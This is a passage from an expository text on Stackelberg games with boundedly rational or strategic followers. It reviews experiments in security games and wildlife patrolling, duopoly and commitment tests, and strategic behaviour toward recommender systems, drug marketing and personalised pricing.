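| best response | 0.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

Against a follower with $\lambda=10$, the leader should stay well away from the boundary, so that going left is a clear mistake for him. Just inside it, with 0.49 on row 1, she would get 3.49 against a best-responding follower but only 2.59 against this one. A follower who picks at random cannot be influenced, so against him she plays row 1.

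Yang and colleagues computed the defender's best strategy against an attacker who errs in this way. They also tried prospect theory, in which people overrate small probabilities, underrate large ones, and mind losses about twice as much as they enjoy equal gains. The quantal response strategy earned the defender more than COBRA, the best earlier method. COBRA assumes the attacker may choose any target nearly as good for him as his best one, and it maximizes the defender's payoff in the worst of those cases.

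### Limiting the damage without a model

A defender who uses quantal response needs a value for $\lambda$, and security agencies seldom have much data on their attackers. Pita, John and colleagues, in *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*, proposed a method called MATCH that does not predict mistakes at all. It only requires that a mistake which is cheap for the attacker must not be expensive for the defender. Let $j^*$ be the best response to $x$, and let $\gamma$ be the payoff the leader counts on, which is at most $u^L(x,j^*)$. MATCH chooses $x$ to make $\gamma$ as large as possible while

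$$\beta\,\big(u^F(x,j^*)-u^F(x,j)\big)\ \ge\ \gamma-u^L(x,j)\qquad\text{for every other action } j.$$

In the two-by-two game, the leader loses 2 whenever the follower goes left instead of right. With $\beta=4$ she accepts a loss of at most four times his, so he must lose at least $1/2$ by going left. His loss is $1-2p$, so her best choice is $p=1/4$, which earns her 3.25 if he goes right. A very large $\beta$ gives the usual Stackelberg commitment, and $\beta=0$ gives the strategy with the best worst case. With $\beta=1$, she could count on at most 2 in this game, no more than in simultaneous play, so the right $\beta$ depends on the payoffs.

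Pita and colleagues compared MATCH with the quantal response strategy in 104 security games, in which 363 people made 8,823 choices. They kept $\beta$ at 1 and set $\lambda$ at about 0.75, so one extra point of expected payoff makes people about 2.1 times as likely to choose a gate. They picked 100 of the games so that the two strategies ranged from nearly identical to very different. The defender did significantly better with MATCH in 42 of these 100 games and with quantal response in 6. The other 52 showed no significant difference, but only 25 to 42 people played each game, so this is weak evidence that the strategies are equally good.

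Quantal response also described the players badly. A statistical test rejected its predicted distribution of choices in 83 of the 100 games. To see whether a poor value of $\lambda$ was the cause, Pita and colleagues estimated it again for each of 15 games and got values from 0.01 to 1.39. With the new values, MATCH was still significantly better in 8 games, and there was no clear winner in the other 7. They had chosen all 15 from the games that MATCH had won, so the comparison favoured MATCH. But the test still rejected the predicted choices in all 15 games.

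### Weighing risk and reward separately

Quantal response assumes that players compare expected payoffs and make random mistakes. Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, kept the random mistakes but dropped the expected payoffs. In their model, SUQR (subjective utility quantal response), a player scores target $j$ by adding up what he sees on the screen:

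$$\hat u_j=w_1c_j+w_2R_j+w_3P_j,$$

where $c_j$ is the probability of a guard, $R_j$ the reward and $P_j$ the (negative) penalty. The score then takes the place of $\lambda u^F$ in the quantal response formula. From ten games played by 33 people, they estimated the weights as −9.85, 0.37 and 0.15.

The two models can rank the same targets differently. Suppose one gate has a reward of 9, a penalty of −1 and a guard half the time, and another has a reward of 4, a penalty of −2 and a guard a fifth of the time. The first is worth 4 on average and the second 2.8, so quantal response with $\lambda=0.76$ makes the first about 2.5 times as likely to be chosen. SUQR makes the second about 2.6 times as likely, because it accounts for people avoiding guards more than expected payoffs justify.

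On a separate set of 100 games, SUQR's predictions passed the statistical test in 51% of games and quantal response's predictions passed in 8%. Adding the defender's own payoffs to the score lowered SUQR's pass rate to 44%. Nguyen and colleagues then computed defender strategies from SUQR and tested them against MATCH in 22 games. Across all their experiments, 547 people made 11,102 choices. The table shows the number of games with a statistically significant difference.

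| Players and game | SUQR strategy better | No clear difference | MATCH better |
|---|---|---|---|
| online workers, 8 targets | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| the same, with an improved MATCH | 5 | 14 | 3 |
| intelligence experts, 8 targets | 6 | 13 | 3 |
| online workers, 24 targets | 8 | 11 | 3 |
| the same, with new weights | 11 | 10 | 1 |

The improved MATCH measures the attacker's loss by the SUQR score and uses a tuned $\beta$. This removes most of SUQR's advantage over MATCH, so describing the attacker better seems to matter more than whether the model predicts mistakes or guards against them.

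The experts were 27 current and former members of an elite Israeli intelligence unit. They played somewhat closer to best response than the online workers, with an estimated $\lambda$ of 0.91 against 0.77, but were still far from the perfectly rational attacker that DOBSS assumes. The SUQR strategy earned more against them than the DOBSS strategy in all 22 games, and significantly more in 19.

### Five rounds with the same players

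All these experiments treated each game as a single encounter. In *A Game of Thrones* (2015), Kar, Fang and colleagues asked the same people to return for five rounds. Each person played a poacher who sets a snare in one of 25 cells of a wildlife park. A map showed the probability of a ranger being in each cell, but the nine cells with rangers were drawn only after the player chose. After each round, the defender fitted a model to all the attacks so far and used it to compute the next patrol strategy. Kar and colleagues tested five ways of choosing patrol strategies on four maps with different distributions of animals, using a new group for each combination. A group took an average of 2.3 weeks to finish, and about 38 people per group played all five rounds.

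SUQR failed at the start. Fitted to the first round, it gave a positive weight to the probability of meeting a ranger, as if poachers liked guarded cells. A defender who believes this should not randomize, which would leave 16 of the 25 cells always unguarded. When Kar and colleagues tried such a strategy, the defender lost an average of 4.75 animals per attack.

The players in fact avoided heavily guarded cells but hardly distinguished between lightly and moderately guarded ones, a pattern that a straight line cannot describe. Kar and colleagues therefore replaced the probability $c$ in the score with a curve,

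$$f(c)=\frac{\delta c^{\eta}}{\delta c^{\eta}+(1-c)^{\eta}}.$$

In one fit, $\delta$ was 1.2 and $\eta$ was 1.6, which turns a 10% chance of a ranger into about 3% and a 75% chance into about 87%. Prospect theory predicts the opposite distortion. Dehghani Abbasi, Short and colleagues found the same S-shaped curve in *Human Adversaries in Opportunistic Crime Security Games*, where 167 people collected stars at metro stations while avoiding patrols. The curve describes choices, though, so it may reflect a dislike of serious risks as much as a misreading of the probabilities.

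Players also reacted to luck. Kar and colleagues counted how often people returned to the same kind of cell, one similar to their last in ranger probability, animals, penalty and distance. On average, 75% of those who had just succeeded did so, compared with 52% of those who had just failed. People who like a cell may keep choosing it regardless, so Kar (2017), in *When AI helps Wildlife Conservation*, ran a cleaner test. One group played with no rangers, so everyone succeeded, while the other played with a ranger in every cell, so everyone failed. When both groups saw the same probabilities again in a second round, 96% of the first group went back to the same or a similar cell, compared with 36% of the second.

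Kar and colleagues' model SHARP adds this reaction to SUQR and the probability curve. It gives each kind of cell an attractiveness, which is the number of successful attacks minus the number of failed ones, divided by the total and averaged over the rounds. Attractive cells then seem less dangerous and more rewarding to the attacker. In one of their examples, the score of a cell where all nine attacks had succeeded rises by about 1.1, which triples its odds of attack relative to a cell whose score has not changed. The model applies the effect at a quarter of its full strength after the first round and at full strength after the fourth, because early data cover few situations.

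This caution matters because the other fitted models did worst in the second round. On one map, the defender lost 5.26 per attack using SUQR with the probability curve and 0.10 using SHARP. Repeating the first round's strategy, the one with the best worst case, would have lost only 0.18. Players had seen only a narrow range of probabilities in the first round, so the fitted model had to extrapolate to the rest. SUQR with the curve later did better than the worst-case strategy in some rounds, but its total over five rounds was higher on only one of the four maps. SHARP did better than every alternative throughout.

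People also differ from one another, as a Bayesian leader would expect. After a failure, some players kept attacking the same kind of cell and others switched at once. One model allowed for this by estimating separate weights for every attack, which treats the players as a mixture of types. It earned the defender the least of all the models, presumably because a single attack reveals very little about the attacker.

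The defender pooled the attacks of dozens of people, so no single player could do much to change the next strategy by acting against his own interest. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about forward-looking followers who mislead a leader on purpose.

### Wildlife experts in Indonesia

*Comparing human behavior models in repeated Stackelberg security games* (2016) extended the study to wildlife security experts in Indonesia. Kar describes 33 participants from local government and conservation groups in two provinces of Sumatra, who played four rounds against SHARP. Of those who succeeded in the first round, 96% returned to the same or a similar target in the second, compared with 78% of online workers on the same map. SHARP was designed to account for this, and the defender did much better in that round than against the online workers. Her payoff fell in the third round, by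 which time Kar thinks the experts had noticed how the patrols adapted and had changed their choices.

The experts played only against SHARP, so it is unknown whether a simpler strategy would have done as well against them, although the journal article presents the experiment as a demonstration of SHARP's superiority. Their choices do support the claim that people repeat what worked, and they show the same S-shaped curve. The experts protect animals for a living, so they may know how poachers work without sharing their motives.

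### Followers who retaliate

In security games, a player has little reason to care about the computer's payoff, but a firm that follows a rival may care a great deal about the rival's profit. In the duopoly described at the beginning, the follower's best response to the leader's 6 units is 3. If he makes 4 instead, he lowers his own profit by 1 and the leader's by 6. A leader who expects this would rather make 4 units, as in simultaneous play.

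Steffen Huck, Wieland Müller and Hans-Theo Normann ran Stackelberg markets in the laboratory in 2001. Total output was higher than when firms chose at the same time, as the theory predicts, but leaders produced less than predicted and followers produced more. Random mistakes alone do not explain the followers' extra output well. A follower loses the same profit by producing one unit too many as by producing one too few, so quantal response predicts errors in both directions about equally often. Followers' dislike of earning much less than the leader explains the extra output better.

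In a later experiment, the same three economists let each firm decide whether to choose its output early or wait and see. The theory being tested predicts that one firm will lead and the other will follow. That outcome was extremely rare, and the firms often chose the simultaneous-move quantities instead. This fits von Stackelberg's doubt that either firm would accept following.

### Seeing the commitment and believing it

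Commitment also requires that the follower see the leader's move. Kyle Bagwell argued in 1995 that even a small chance of misreading it could remove the whole advantage of a pure commitment. Suppose that in the first two-by-two game the follower is certain the leader will play row 2, but he misreads her move 1% of the time. If he sees row 1, he should conclude that he misread it and still go right. She can therefore switch to row 1 without changing his response, so her commitment to row 2 fails.

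People do not seem to reason this way. Huck and Müller tested the argument in 2000 and found no support for it among experienced players. In 2004, John Morgan and Felix Várdy charged followers to see the leader's move. Leaders kept most of their advantage when the price was low and lost it when the price was high.

A randomised commitment is harder to observe than a single move. Participants in the security experiments see the probabilities on screen, but an attacker outside the laboratory has to estimate them. If a guard visits a site on 30% of nights, someone who watches for ten nights has about a 30% chance of making an estimate that is off by 20 percentage points or more. Poachers may also know only about old patrols, so Kar tested a model that predicts attacks from the previous period's patrols instead of the current ones.

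A player may not believe the probabilities shown on the screen, and Kar's test with forced successes and failures can be read this way. The displayed probabilities in that test were false, because there were rangers either everywhere or nowhere. Had they been true, one success or failure would have carried no information, and a best-responding player would have had no reason to change cells. Since they were false, a player who treated his own result as evidence about the rangers was reasoning sensibly, and we cannot tell from the experiment whether players were doing this or being superstitious.

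### From old games to new ones

A leader needs a model of followers mainly for commitments she has not yet tried. Quantal response predicts these poorly, since the best $\lambda$ varied more than a hundredfold between games. The SUQR weights carry over better. Estimated from 33 people, they still helped against intelligence experts and in games with three times as many targets, though their advantage over MATCH shrank until Nguyen and colleagues re-estimated them. But they failed in the poaching game, where a new layout and new probabilities turned the main weight positive.

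Even the richer models improve predictions only modestly. Dehghani Abbasi and colleagues fitted their models to 70% of the choices in the metro game and predicted the rest. The typical error in the predicted probability of a move was 0.196 for perfect rationality, 0.187 for quantal response and 0.164 for the best combination of SUQR and prospect theory. The predicted choices came from the same four station maps as the fitted ones, so the test was easier than predicting behaviour in a new game.

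Recent theory includes methods with and without a model of the follower. *Active Inverse Methods in Stackelberg Games with Bounded Rationality* (Chen, Lei and colleagues, 2025) has the leader choose the actions that will teach her most about a quantal-response follower's costs. She learns faster this way in simulations, where the follower obeys the quantal-response formula exactly. *Online Learning of Strategic Defense against Ecological Adversaries under Partial Observability* (Purathekandy and Subramani, 2026) uses no model of the attackers, which are elephants. Its method adds random noise to past results before choosing where to put guards, much like the imaginary followers described earlier.

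The hardest test so far uses real poaching records. Kar studied 13 years of ranger data covering 2,522 cells of one square kilometre in Queen Elizabeth National Park, Uganda. The records contained too few attacks to fit SHARP. CAPTURE, a model in the same family as SUQR, sometimes predicted an almost certain attack in 80% of the cells. Simple decision trees, which sort cells by yes-or-no questions about features such as terrain and distance to roads, predicted attacks better. Ford and Kar compared 41 models on two years of these data, then sent rangers where a combination of decision trees predicted attacks. In one month, the patrols found a poached elephant and more than a dozen snares that poachers had not yet set.

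## Predicting responses to personalised offers and recommendations

Like the defenders in the security experiments, online platforms and shops need a model of how people choose, but for millions of people instead of a few hundred. They also adjust what each person sees based on that person's past behaviour. The platform or seller is the leader, its rule for recommendations or prices is the commitment, and the customer's tastes are their type.

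| Leader | Commitment | Follower's type | Follower's actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| video platform | a rule that turns viewing records into recommendations | how likely he is to enjoy each kind of video | watch, skip, like |
| online shop | a rule that turns customer records into prices or coupons | the most he would pay | buy, wait, hide his identity |
| drug company | a rule for choosing which material a physician receives | what kind of evidence persuades him | prescribe, defer, ignore |

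A platform rarely promises to keep its rule, but if the rule stays unchanged for months, a user who learns how it works is in much the same position as a follower who has seen a dynamic policy. If he looks ahead, he chooses what to click partly to influence what he will see next, so his clicks no longer reflect only his tastes.

### Steering a recommender

Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata (2023), in *Recommending to Strategic Users*, model this in three phases:

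1. The platform commits to a rule that decides, from what a user watches at the start, what it will show him afterwards.
2. In the "cold start", when the platform knows nothing about the user, it shows him a mixture of content and he decides how much of each kind to watch.
3. The platform applies the rule to his record and shows him the kind of content that it selects.

Users know the rule. The platform and its users have the same payoff, so they have no conflict of interest.

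Haupt and colleagues compare two platforms. The first expects users to respond to its rule and chooses the best rule with that in mind, as in a Bayesian Stackelberg equilibrium. The second naively assumes that people watch exactly what they like and picks the rule that would be best if they did, although users in fact respond to that rule.

Their main example has majority clips, minority clips and mainstream clips. Suppose majority users enjoy all majority clips, 90% of mainstream clips and no minority clips, while minority users enjoy 90% of mainstream clips, 90% of minority clips and no majority clips. A user gets 1 from watching a clip he likes, −1 from watching one he dislikes and 0 from skipping. The cold start lasts one clip on average, and each clip is equally likely to be of any kind. His payoff from the later phase is twice the probability that he likes the kind of clip he is shown.

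The naive platform shows minority clips to anyone who has watched a minority clip or no clips at all, and majority clips to everyone else. A minority user can respond in several ways.

| Minority user's plan | Payoff in the cold start | Chance of minority clips later | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| watch whatever he likes | 0.60 | 81% | 2.05 |
| skip all mainstream clips | 0.30 | 100% | 2.10 |
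| also watch minority clips he dislikes | 0.27 | 100% | 2.07 |

A minority user does best by skipping mainstream clips, although he would enjoy nearly all of them. If he watched one and happened to see no minority clip, the platform would take him for a majority user. Haupt and colleagues predict that he will also watch minority clips he dislikes, to look more typical of his group. Under this rule he has no reason to, because skipping all mainstream clips already guarantees him minority clips. Their general theorem does not depend on that prediction. If the rule serves at least two kinds of content and users care enough about the future, there is no equilibrium in which all users watch exactly what they like.

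The naive platform then misreads its data. It sees minority users skip every mainstream clip and concludes that they dislike them. If 45% of users belong to the minority, its records imply that users would enjoy only about half of all mainstream clips, when in fact everyone enjoys 90% of them. (The formula that Haupt and colleagues print for the minority's share gives more than half, apparently because of a sign error.)

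If the platform showed everyone mainstream clips regardless of what they watched, users would have no reason to distort their choices. Minority users would get 2.4 and majority users 2.43, compared with 2.10 and about 1.57 under the personalised rule. The example is unfavourable to personalisation because the cold start is so short that about half of the majority users watch nothing and then get minority clips.

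Distorted choices also affect other users. Haupt and colleagues prove, for two types, that a user would do at least as well if everyone else of his type watched honestly. When many minority users exaggerate, the platform expects exaggerated behaviour from that group, so it is less likely to recognise a member who does not exaggerate.

Haupt and colleagues surveyed 100 American TikTok users in the winter of 2022–23 to find out whether people behave like this. About 60% said they do things to influence their feed. Around 30% said they would watch different things in a private mode that recorded nothing, and some of them avoid certain videos only because these would "clog" the feed. The minority user in the example does the same when he skips clips he would enjoy. The sample was small and older than TikTok's usual audience, and people were describing their own behaviour. The survey shows that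 users are familiar with the idea, but not how often they act on it or whether it works.

### A music player with random songs

Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, observed behaviour directly. They recruited 750 people online and analysed 657 of them, excluding those who had technical problems, failed attention checks or behaved in extreme ways. Each person spent two five-minute sessions using a music player that the researchers had built, with buttons to like, dislike, skip and restart songs.

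In the experiment, half of the participants learned at the start that an algorithm would analyse their choices and recommend music to them at the end. The other half learned only that the study was about the music people in general like. Before the second session, participants also received one of three instructions. Some read that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, others read that it would give more weight to how long they listened, and the rest were asked to behave as they would on a service such as Spotify.

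In both sessions the music player picked songs at random for everyone. If the songs had depended on earlier clicks, Cen and colleagues could not have separated people's reactions to the songs from their reactions to the algorithm.

| Comparison | Change in the number of songs liked or disliked |
|---|---|
| told that likes count, compared with no information | +2.9 |
| told that listening time counts, compared with no information | −3.0 |
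| told to expect recommendations, compared with not told | +3.6 |

Participants who thought likes counted rated 11.7 songs on average, while those who thought listening time counted rated 6.4. That is about 1.8 times as many, though the paper's abstract gives the ratio as 1.9. Participants who expected recommendations also skipped more songs within five seconds and spent less time on each song, as if sorting through the music quickly to give the algorithm more data.

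Participants may also have adjusted their behaviour to please the researchers. Cen and colleagues reply that the instruction about listening time reduced likes without mentioning them. This is not a strong reply, because a participant trying to help may well decide that likes matter less after hearing that time matters. The effect of expecting recommendations is better evidence, since each person saw only one description of the study and could not easily guess what the other group had been told. This effect was about three times as large among frequent users of music services as among infrequent ones, which makes sense if frequent users gain more from good recommendations.

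In theory, a forward-looking user should care how the algorithm learns only if it will later choose songs for him, so the instructions should have mattered more to people who expected recommendations. Cen and colleagues found no clear sign of this. They suggest that people bring habits from real platforms into the experiment, which is plausible but would mean that some of the behaviour was not a calculated response to the experiment itself.

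Afterwards, participants answered an open question about whether they ever try to "talk" to an algorithm or hide things from it. About 47% described doing so, 28% did not, and the other answers were unclear. During the experiment, one participant had liked a song he hated because he wanted to hear similar bands. Others used private browsing or kept separate accounts. ChatGPT sorted the answers in ten runs, and the share it counted as strategic varied widely, so the 47% is a rough figure. The question also gave examples of the behaviour, which may have encouraged people to report it.

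### Do users plan or strategise?

In *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems*, Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz (2023) expect most users of recommender systems to behave non-strategically. They think users will mostly pick the option they like best at the moment, and few will reason about the system as a whole. They expect more strategic behaviour from the people who make videos or sell products, whose income depends on what the system recommends.

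Part of the disagreement is over terminology. Boutilier and colleagues call behaviour strategic when it anticipates the reactions of other agents. If a listener plays a song he dislikes to get more music by the same artist, believing that the system follows a fixed rule or acts in his interest, they call this planning, whereas Cen and colleagues call it strategic. The distinction makes little difference in a Stackelberg game, because a follower who has seen the leader's policy only needs to plan against it. Whichever term is used, a recommender that treats every click as a sign of taste will wrongly infer that this listener likes the song.

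The remaining disagreement is about how common such planning is and how far ahead people think. Boutilier and colleagues offer no data on this. The experiment shows that average behaviour shifts when people's beliefs about the algorithm change, but not how many people shifted. Cen and colleagues also did not test whether people who steer their recommendations get better ones.

### Marketing drugs to physicians

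Mishra, who works at the drug company Roche, applies the theory to marketing in *Personalization as a Game* (2026), treating a company as the leader and a physician as the follower. The physician's type is a list of numbers that describe, among other things, how strongly clinical evidence, colleagues' opinions, patients' outcomes and insurance coverage influence the physician. The physician's choices follow a quantal response model, and the company updates its beliefs about the type with Bayes' rule.

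In one worked example, the company assigns a probability of 0.35 to a physician being persuaded mainly by evidence, 0.45 to his being persuaded mainly by colleagues and 0.20 to his being persuaded mainly by patients' stories. It first invites him to a webinar with a well-known specialist, the option with the highest expected payoff. He replies that he needs more data. A physician of the evidence type is much more likely to give this reply, so the probability of that type rises to 0.57, and the company sends detailed clinical results next. A language model writes the material.

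Mishra tested the system on both simulated and real data. The simulated data cover 50,000 physicians, whose responses come from the same quantal response formula that the system uses to interpret them. Good results on these data show that the method can recover types when its assumptions hold. The real data cover 2,847 cancer clinicians whom an unnamed drug company contacted by email, visits and webinars over 18 months, and record whether their prescribing changed.

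Each method is scored by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. After six months, the full system scored 0.801 on the real data. The abstract reports a 34% gain over the "state of the art", but the gain is that large only against the weakest alternative, which sorts physicians into fixed groups and scored 0.594. The gain over the best competing method, which scored 0.718, is about 12%. Without its game-theoretic part the system scored 0.738, so that part does seem to improve prediction. Because the data are observational, they can show that the system predicts behaviour under the company's existing marketing, but not that physicians would respond as predicted to a new policy.

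Mishra also claims that committing first always gives the company at least as much as a Bayes-Nash equilibrium, which is true under the usual definitions, as an earlier section showed. The paper's further claim, that the company gets strictly more whenever the physician's best response varies with the company's action, is false. In matching pennies, the follower's best response depends on the leader's coin, yet the leader gains nothing by committing.

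The proposition also fails in Mishra's own model. Mishra's definition of a Bayes-Nash equilibrium lets the physician see the company's action before he responds, so for any given piece of marketing material the two problems are the same and commitment adds nothing. Commitment could matter over several rounds, for instance if the company promised not to use his answers to press him harder, but Mishra does not analyse how physicians would respond to such a promise.

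### Prices and coupons outside the laboratory

Prices are easier to study than recommendations because a seller can vary them at random and see who buys. Jean-Pierre Dubé and Sanjog Misra (2023) did this with an online recruiting company, used the responses to work out personalised prices, and tested those prices on other customers. Personalised prices raised expected profit by 19% over the best single price. More than 60% of customers would pay less than the single price, although customers as a group would be worse off.

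*When Agents Shop for You* (Alavi and Nozari, 2026) also cites Benjamin Shiller's finding that browsing histories alone predict well how much people are willing to pay. In 1996, Peter Rossi, Robert McCulloch and Greg Allenby calculated from shopping records that coupons based on even a short purchase history could raise revenue by 2.5 times as much as sending everyone the same coupon.

All this work estimates customers' types in settings where customers have little reason to hide them. A new customer who sees one price does not know that refusing it might get him a lower one. If shoppers learned that buying tuna at full price stopped the coupons, some would buy less at full price, and estimates from the old records would overstate the gain.

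**Customers who wait.** In the theory of prices based on past purchases, whether a seller gains from purchase records depends on how many customers look ahead. In 2014, Jun Li, Nelson Granados and Serguei Netessine estimated from airline bookings that between 5% and 19% of travellers, depending on the estimation method, timed their purchases strategically. This suggests most customers are closer to the theory's myopic buyers, although a traveller who waits for a cheaper fare may not be thinking about what the airline will infer from his choice.

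In 2000 an Amazon customer deleted the cookies that identified him and saw the price of a DVD fall, as Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2019) recount in *Does everyone have a price?* Amazon said it had been testing random discounts and gave refunds to people who had paid more than the average price.

Hiding their tastes does not always help customers. Lin, Duan and Huang (2024), in *Learning From Social Interactions*, analyse a seller who sees how often two friends discuss a product online and infers how similar their tastes are. When the first friend buys, she can charge the second a higher price if they seem alike. In equilibrium, only buyers who value the product highly avoid the conversation, to make the pair look less alike. But they lose the pleasure of talking, and the seller allows for the possibility that they are hiding, so they can end up worse off than if they had not hidden. The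 seller's revenue falls only slightly. This theoretical result depends on the seller knowing that buyers may hide.

When software shops for them, customers may also find it harder to hide how much they would pay. Alavi and Nozari had a language model shop for headphones on behalf of invented customers, whose descriptions suggested a budget between \$50 and \$500 without naming it. A second model read the conversation and estimated the most the customer would pay. On average, its estimate rose by one dollar for every dollar of the intended budget. When the shopping model was instead given the budget as a number and told to keep it secret, the estimate rose by only 21 cents per dollar.

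The shopping model revealed the budget through the features it asked about and its reactions to prices, and removing personal details from the conversation made little difference. But Alavi and Nozari wrote each description to match a particular budget, and real customers' descriptions of themselves may reveal less about what they would pay.

In 2016, Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius ran two Dutch surveys on personalised prices, with about 1,200 people each. More than 80% of respondents considered it unfair and unacceptable for an online shop to charge people different prices for the same product, and 72% leaned towards a ban. When the question described a discount instead, about 65% still objected, and it hardly mattered whether they or someone else got the discount. Supermarket loyalty cards, which also give some customers lower prices, were the most acceptable of the 15 examples.

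These surveys measure opinions, and people may buy from a shop whose prices they call unfair. In a randomised trial published in 2010, Eric Anderson and Duncan Simester measured purchases by over 50,000 customers of a retailer. Customers who had bought an item and later saw the retailer sell it for less bought fewer things from it afterwards. The effect was largest among its most valuable customers, who had bought most recently and paid the highest prices. A seller who counts only the extra sales from a lower price would miss this loss.

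### Assumptions that fail

A Stackelberg prediction assumes that followers see the policy, but users of a platform usually have to guess it. Haupt and colleagues asked participants what they would watch to get more sports videos. Most chose clips about beard-cutting and weight loss, and more than half explained their choices in terms of traditional gender roles. A recommender may not make the same associations. In the music experiment, people adapted to an algorithm that had no influence on the songs they were hearing. A model of their behaviour therefore needs to include what they believe about the rule. Harsanyi's definition of a type covers such private beliefs, but including them makes the list of types much longer.

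A platform can reduce the guesswork by explaining its rule. In the music experiment, short instructions changed the number of ratings by about three songs, so a platform could test different explanations on randomly chosen users and measure how each changes their behaviour. Lin and colleagues' result suggests that a seller loses little by being open about the data she uses.

Bayes' rule can only shift probability among the types on the leader's list, so it can mislead the leader when the follower's true type is missing. Suppose a platform assumes that every user watches either 80% or 20% of the sports clips he sees, and considers the two types equally likely at first. A user then watches 12 clips out of 20. Each clip he watches multiplies the odds of the 80% type by four, and each clip he skips divides them by four. The platform ends up with odds of $4^{12-8}=256$ to 1 that he watches 80%,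 when his actual rate is probably near 60%. More data would make the platform more certain without making it more accurate. Sellers make a similar mistake if their types describe only what customers would pay and not how customers react to unfair treatment.

The platform can add user models to its list, but *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, 2023) shows that this can lower its payoff when users are strategic. The platform can also check its predictions against behaviour. Mishra's system compares observed responses with expected ones and re-estimates its model when the two diverge. A cautious platform can also choose a rule that does reasonably well for users who are not on its list, as the security method MATCH did for attackers who make mistakes.

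Most results about long relationships, including the no-learning theorem, assume that the follower's type is fixed. Boutilier and colleagues point out that people often have no settled opinion about things they have not tried, and that what a recommender shows them helps form their tastes. Someone who hears jazz every day for a month may come to like it. His type then depends partly on the leader's policy, so a model that treats it as fixed cannot predict what he would have liked under another policy.

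A platform can keep testing new items on people instead of relying on old records. This burdens the users who see the test items, while much of the benefit may go to others with similar tastes. Boutilier and colleagues therefore ask how a platform should share this burden fairly among its users.

**Users may not know the prior.** The minority user in Haupt and colleagues' example skips mainstream clips because the platform takes an empty record as a sign of minority tastes, which it does only if the minority is large enough. If the minority were 40% of users instead of 45%, the platform would show majority clips to someone who had watched nothing. The minority user would then gain nothing by skipping mainstream clips he would have enjoyed. The platform may know the size of each group, but a user sees only his own feed and can easily misjudge these sizes. His behaviour then depends on his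 estimate, which the platform does not observe.

Here the leader can choose a rule that does not require users to know the prior. Haupt and colleagues propose an automatic private mode, in which the platform promises to ignore what people do with mainstream content. Users can then watch that content without working out what the platform would infer from their viewing, but the platform learns less about them.

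Even when every assumption about behaviour holds, the theory may allow many equilibria. *Strategy-proof Market Segmentation against Price Discrimination* (Kuang, Li and colleagues, 2022) studies customers who can choose which group a seller places them in. For example, prices on the games platform Steam differ between countries, and customers can use software to appear to be in another country.

Suppose that 50 customers would pay 1 for a product and 50 would pay 3. A single price of 3 earns the seller 150. The following two arrangements are both stable:

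- All 100 customers are in one group, which pays 3. The seller earns 150 and customers gain nothing.
- One group contains all 50 low-value customers and 25 high-value ones, and pays 1. The other 25 high-value customers pay 3. The seller again earns 150, but customers gain 50 in total.

In the cheap group, the seller earns 75 from either price. If one more high-value customer joined, she would earn more by charging 3, so nobody has a reason to join. Smaller cheap groups work the same way, and the customers' total gain can be almost anything between 0 and 50. Kuang and colleagues prove that the seller's profit is the same in every such arrangement. The theory therefore predicts the seller's profit, but only observation can show who pays what.

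### Types estimated under another policy

Prediction is hardest when the leader wants to change her policy, because her data come from people's behaviour under the old one. If followers respond to the policy itself, the old data can mislead her, even if she has a lot of data. The economist Robert Lucas made this objection to models of economic policy in 1976.

Cen, Ilyas and Mądry model the problem as a repeated game in which a platform commits to an algorithm and a list of user models, and the user then decides how to react to what it shows him. In the short term, a strategic user can help a platform whose goals are similar to his, because he sends clearer signals. But his data reflect his response to one algorithm, so the platform cannot safely use them to predict his behaviour under another.

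This affects ordinary product tests. After a platform changes its recommendations, people may click "like" more often because they are trying harder to correct the recommendations, but the platform may conclude that they prefer the new ones.

A platform may try to avoid the problem by measuring something that users control less deliberately, such as how long they pause on a post, but users who find out can change that too. Waiting before using the data, which earlier deterred impatient followers from lying, does not help in this model either, because Cen, Ilyas and Mądry assume that users care about the recommendations they end up with, not how long it takes to get them.

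Haupt and colleagues suggest relying more on likes, follows and other direct feedback, since users can give it without skipping anything they enjoy. The music experiment casts doubt on this. Likes changed more clearly with the instructions than any other behaviour, and some participants said they had clicked "like" on songs they did not enjoy.

A randomised test can solve the problem, but only if the leader randomises its rule rather than individual actions. In the example with three kinds of clips, the cold start already shows clips at random, but minority users still skip the mainstream ones. To learn what they like, the platform would have to assign some users at random to a different rule, such as showing mainstream clips to everyone, and tell them about it. Minority users in that group would watch 90% of the mainstream clips they saw, and the platform would discover its mistake. The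 test must also last long enough for people to understand and believe the new rule. The random prices in Dubé and Misra's study did not provide such a test, because customers were responding to a price and not to a pricing policy they knew about.

A platform can test only a few rules this way, so it needs a model to predict how users would respond to the others. The model has to describe how users respond to the rule as well as which content they like. In their music experiment, Cen and colleagues compared only group averages and did not fit such a model. Their results therefore show the direction in which people adjust, but not how far a given user would adjust to an untested rule.

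Cen, Ilyas and Mądry propose choosing an algorithm that gives users no reason to behave strategically. They call such an algorithm $\kappa$-trustworthy if it also guarantees users an average payoff of at least $\kappa$. Users' behaviour under it reveals their tastes directly. Showing everyone mainstream clips qualifies, and it gives every user in the example a payoff of at least 2.4. But a platform relying on its old records would not choose this rule, because those records imply that nearly half of its users dislike mainstream clips.
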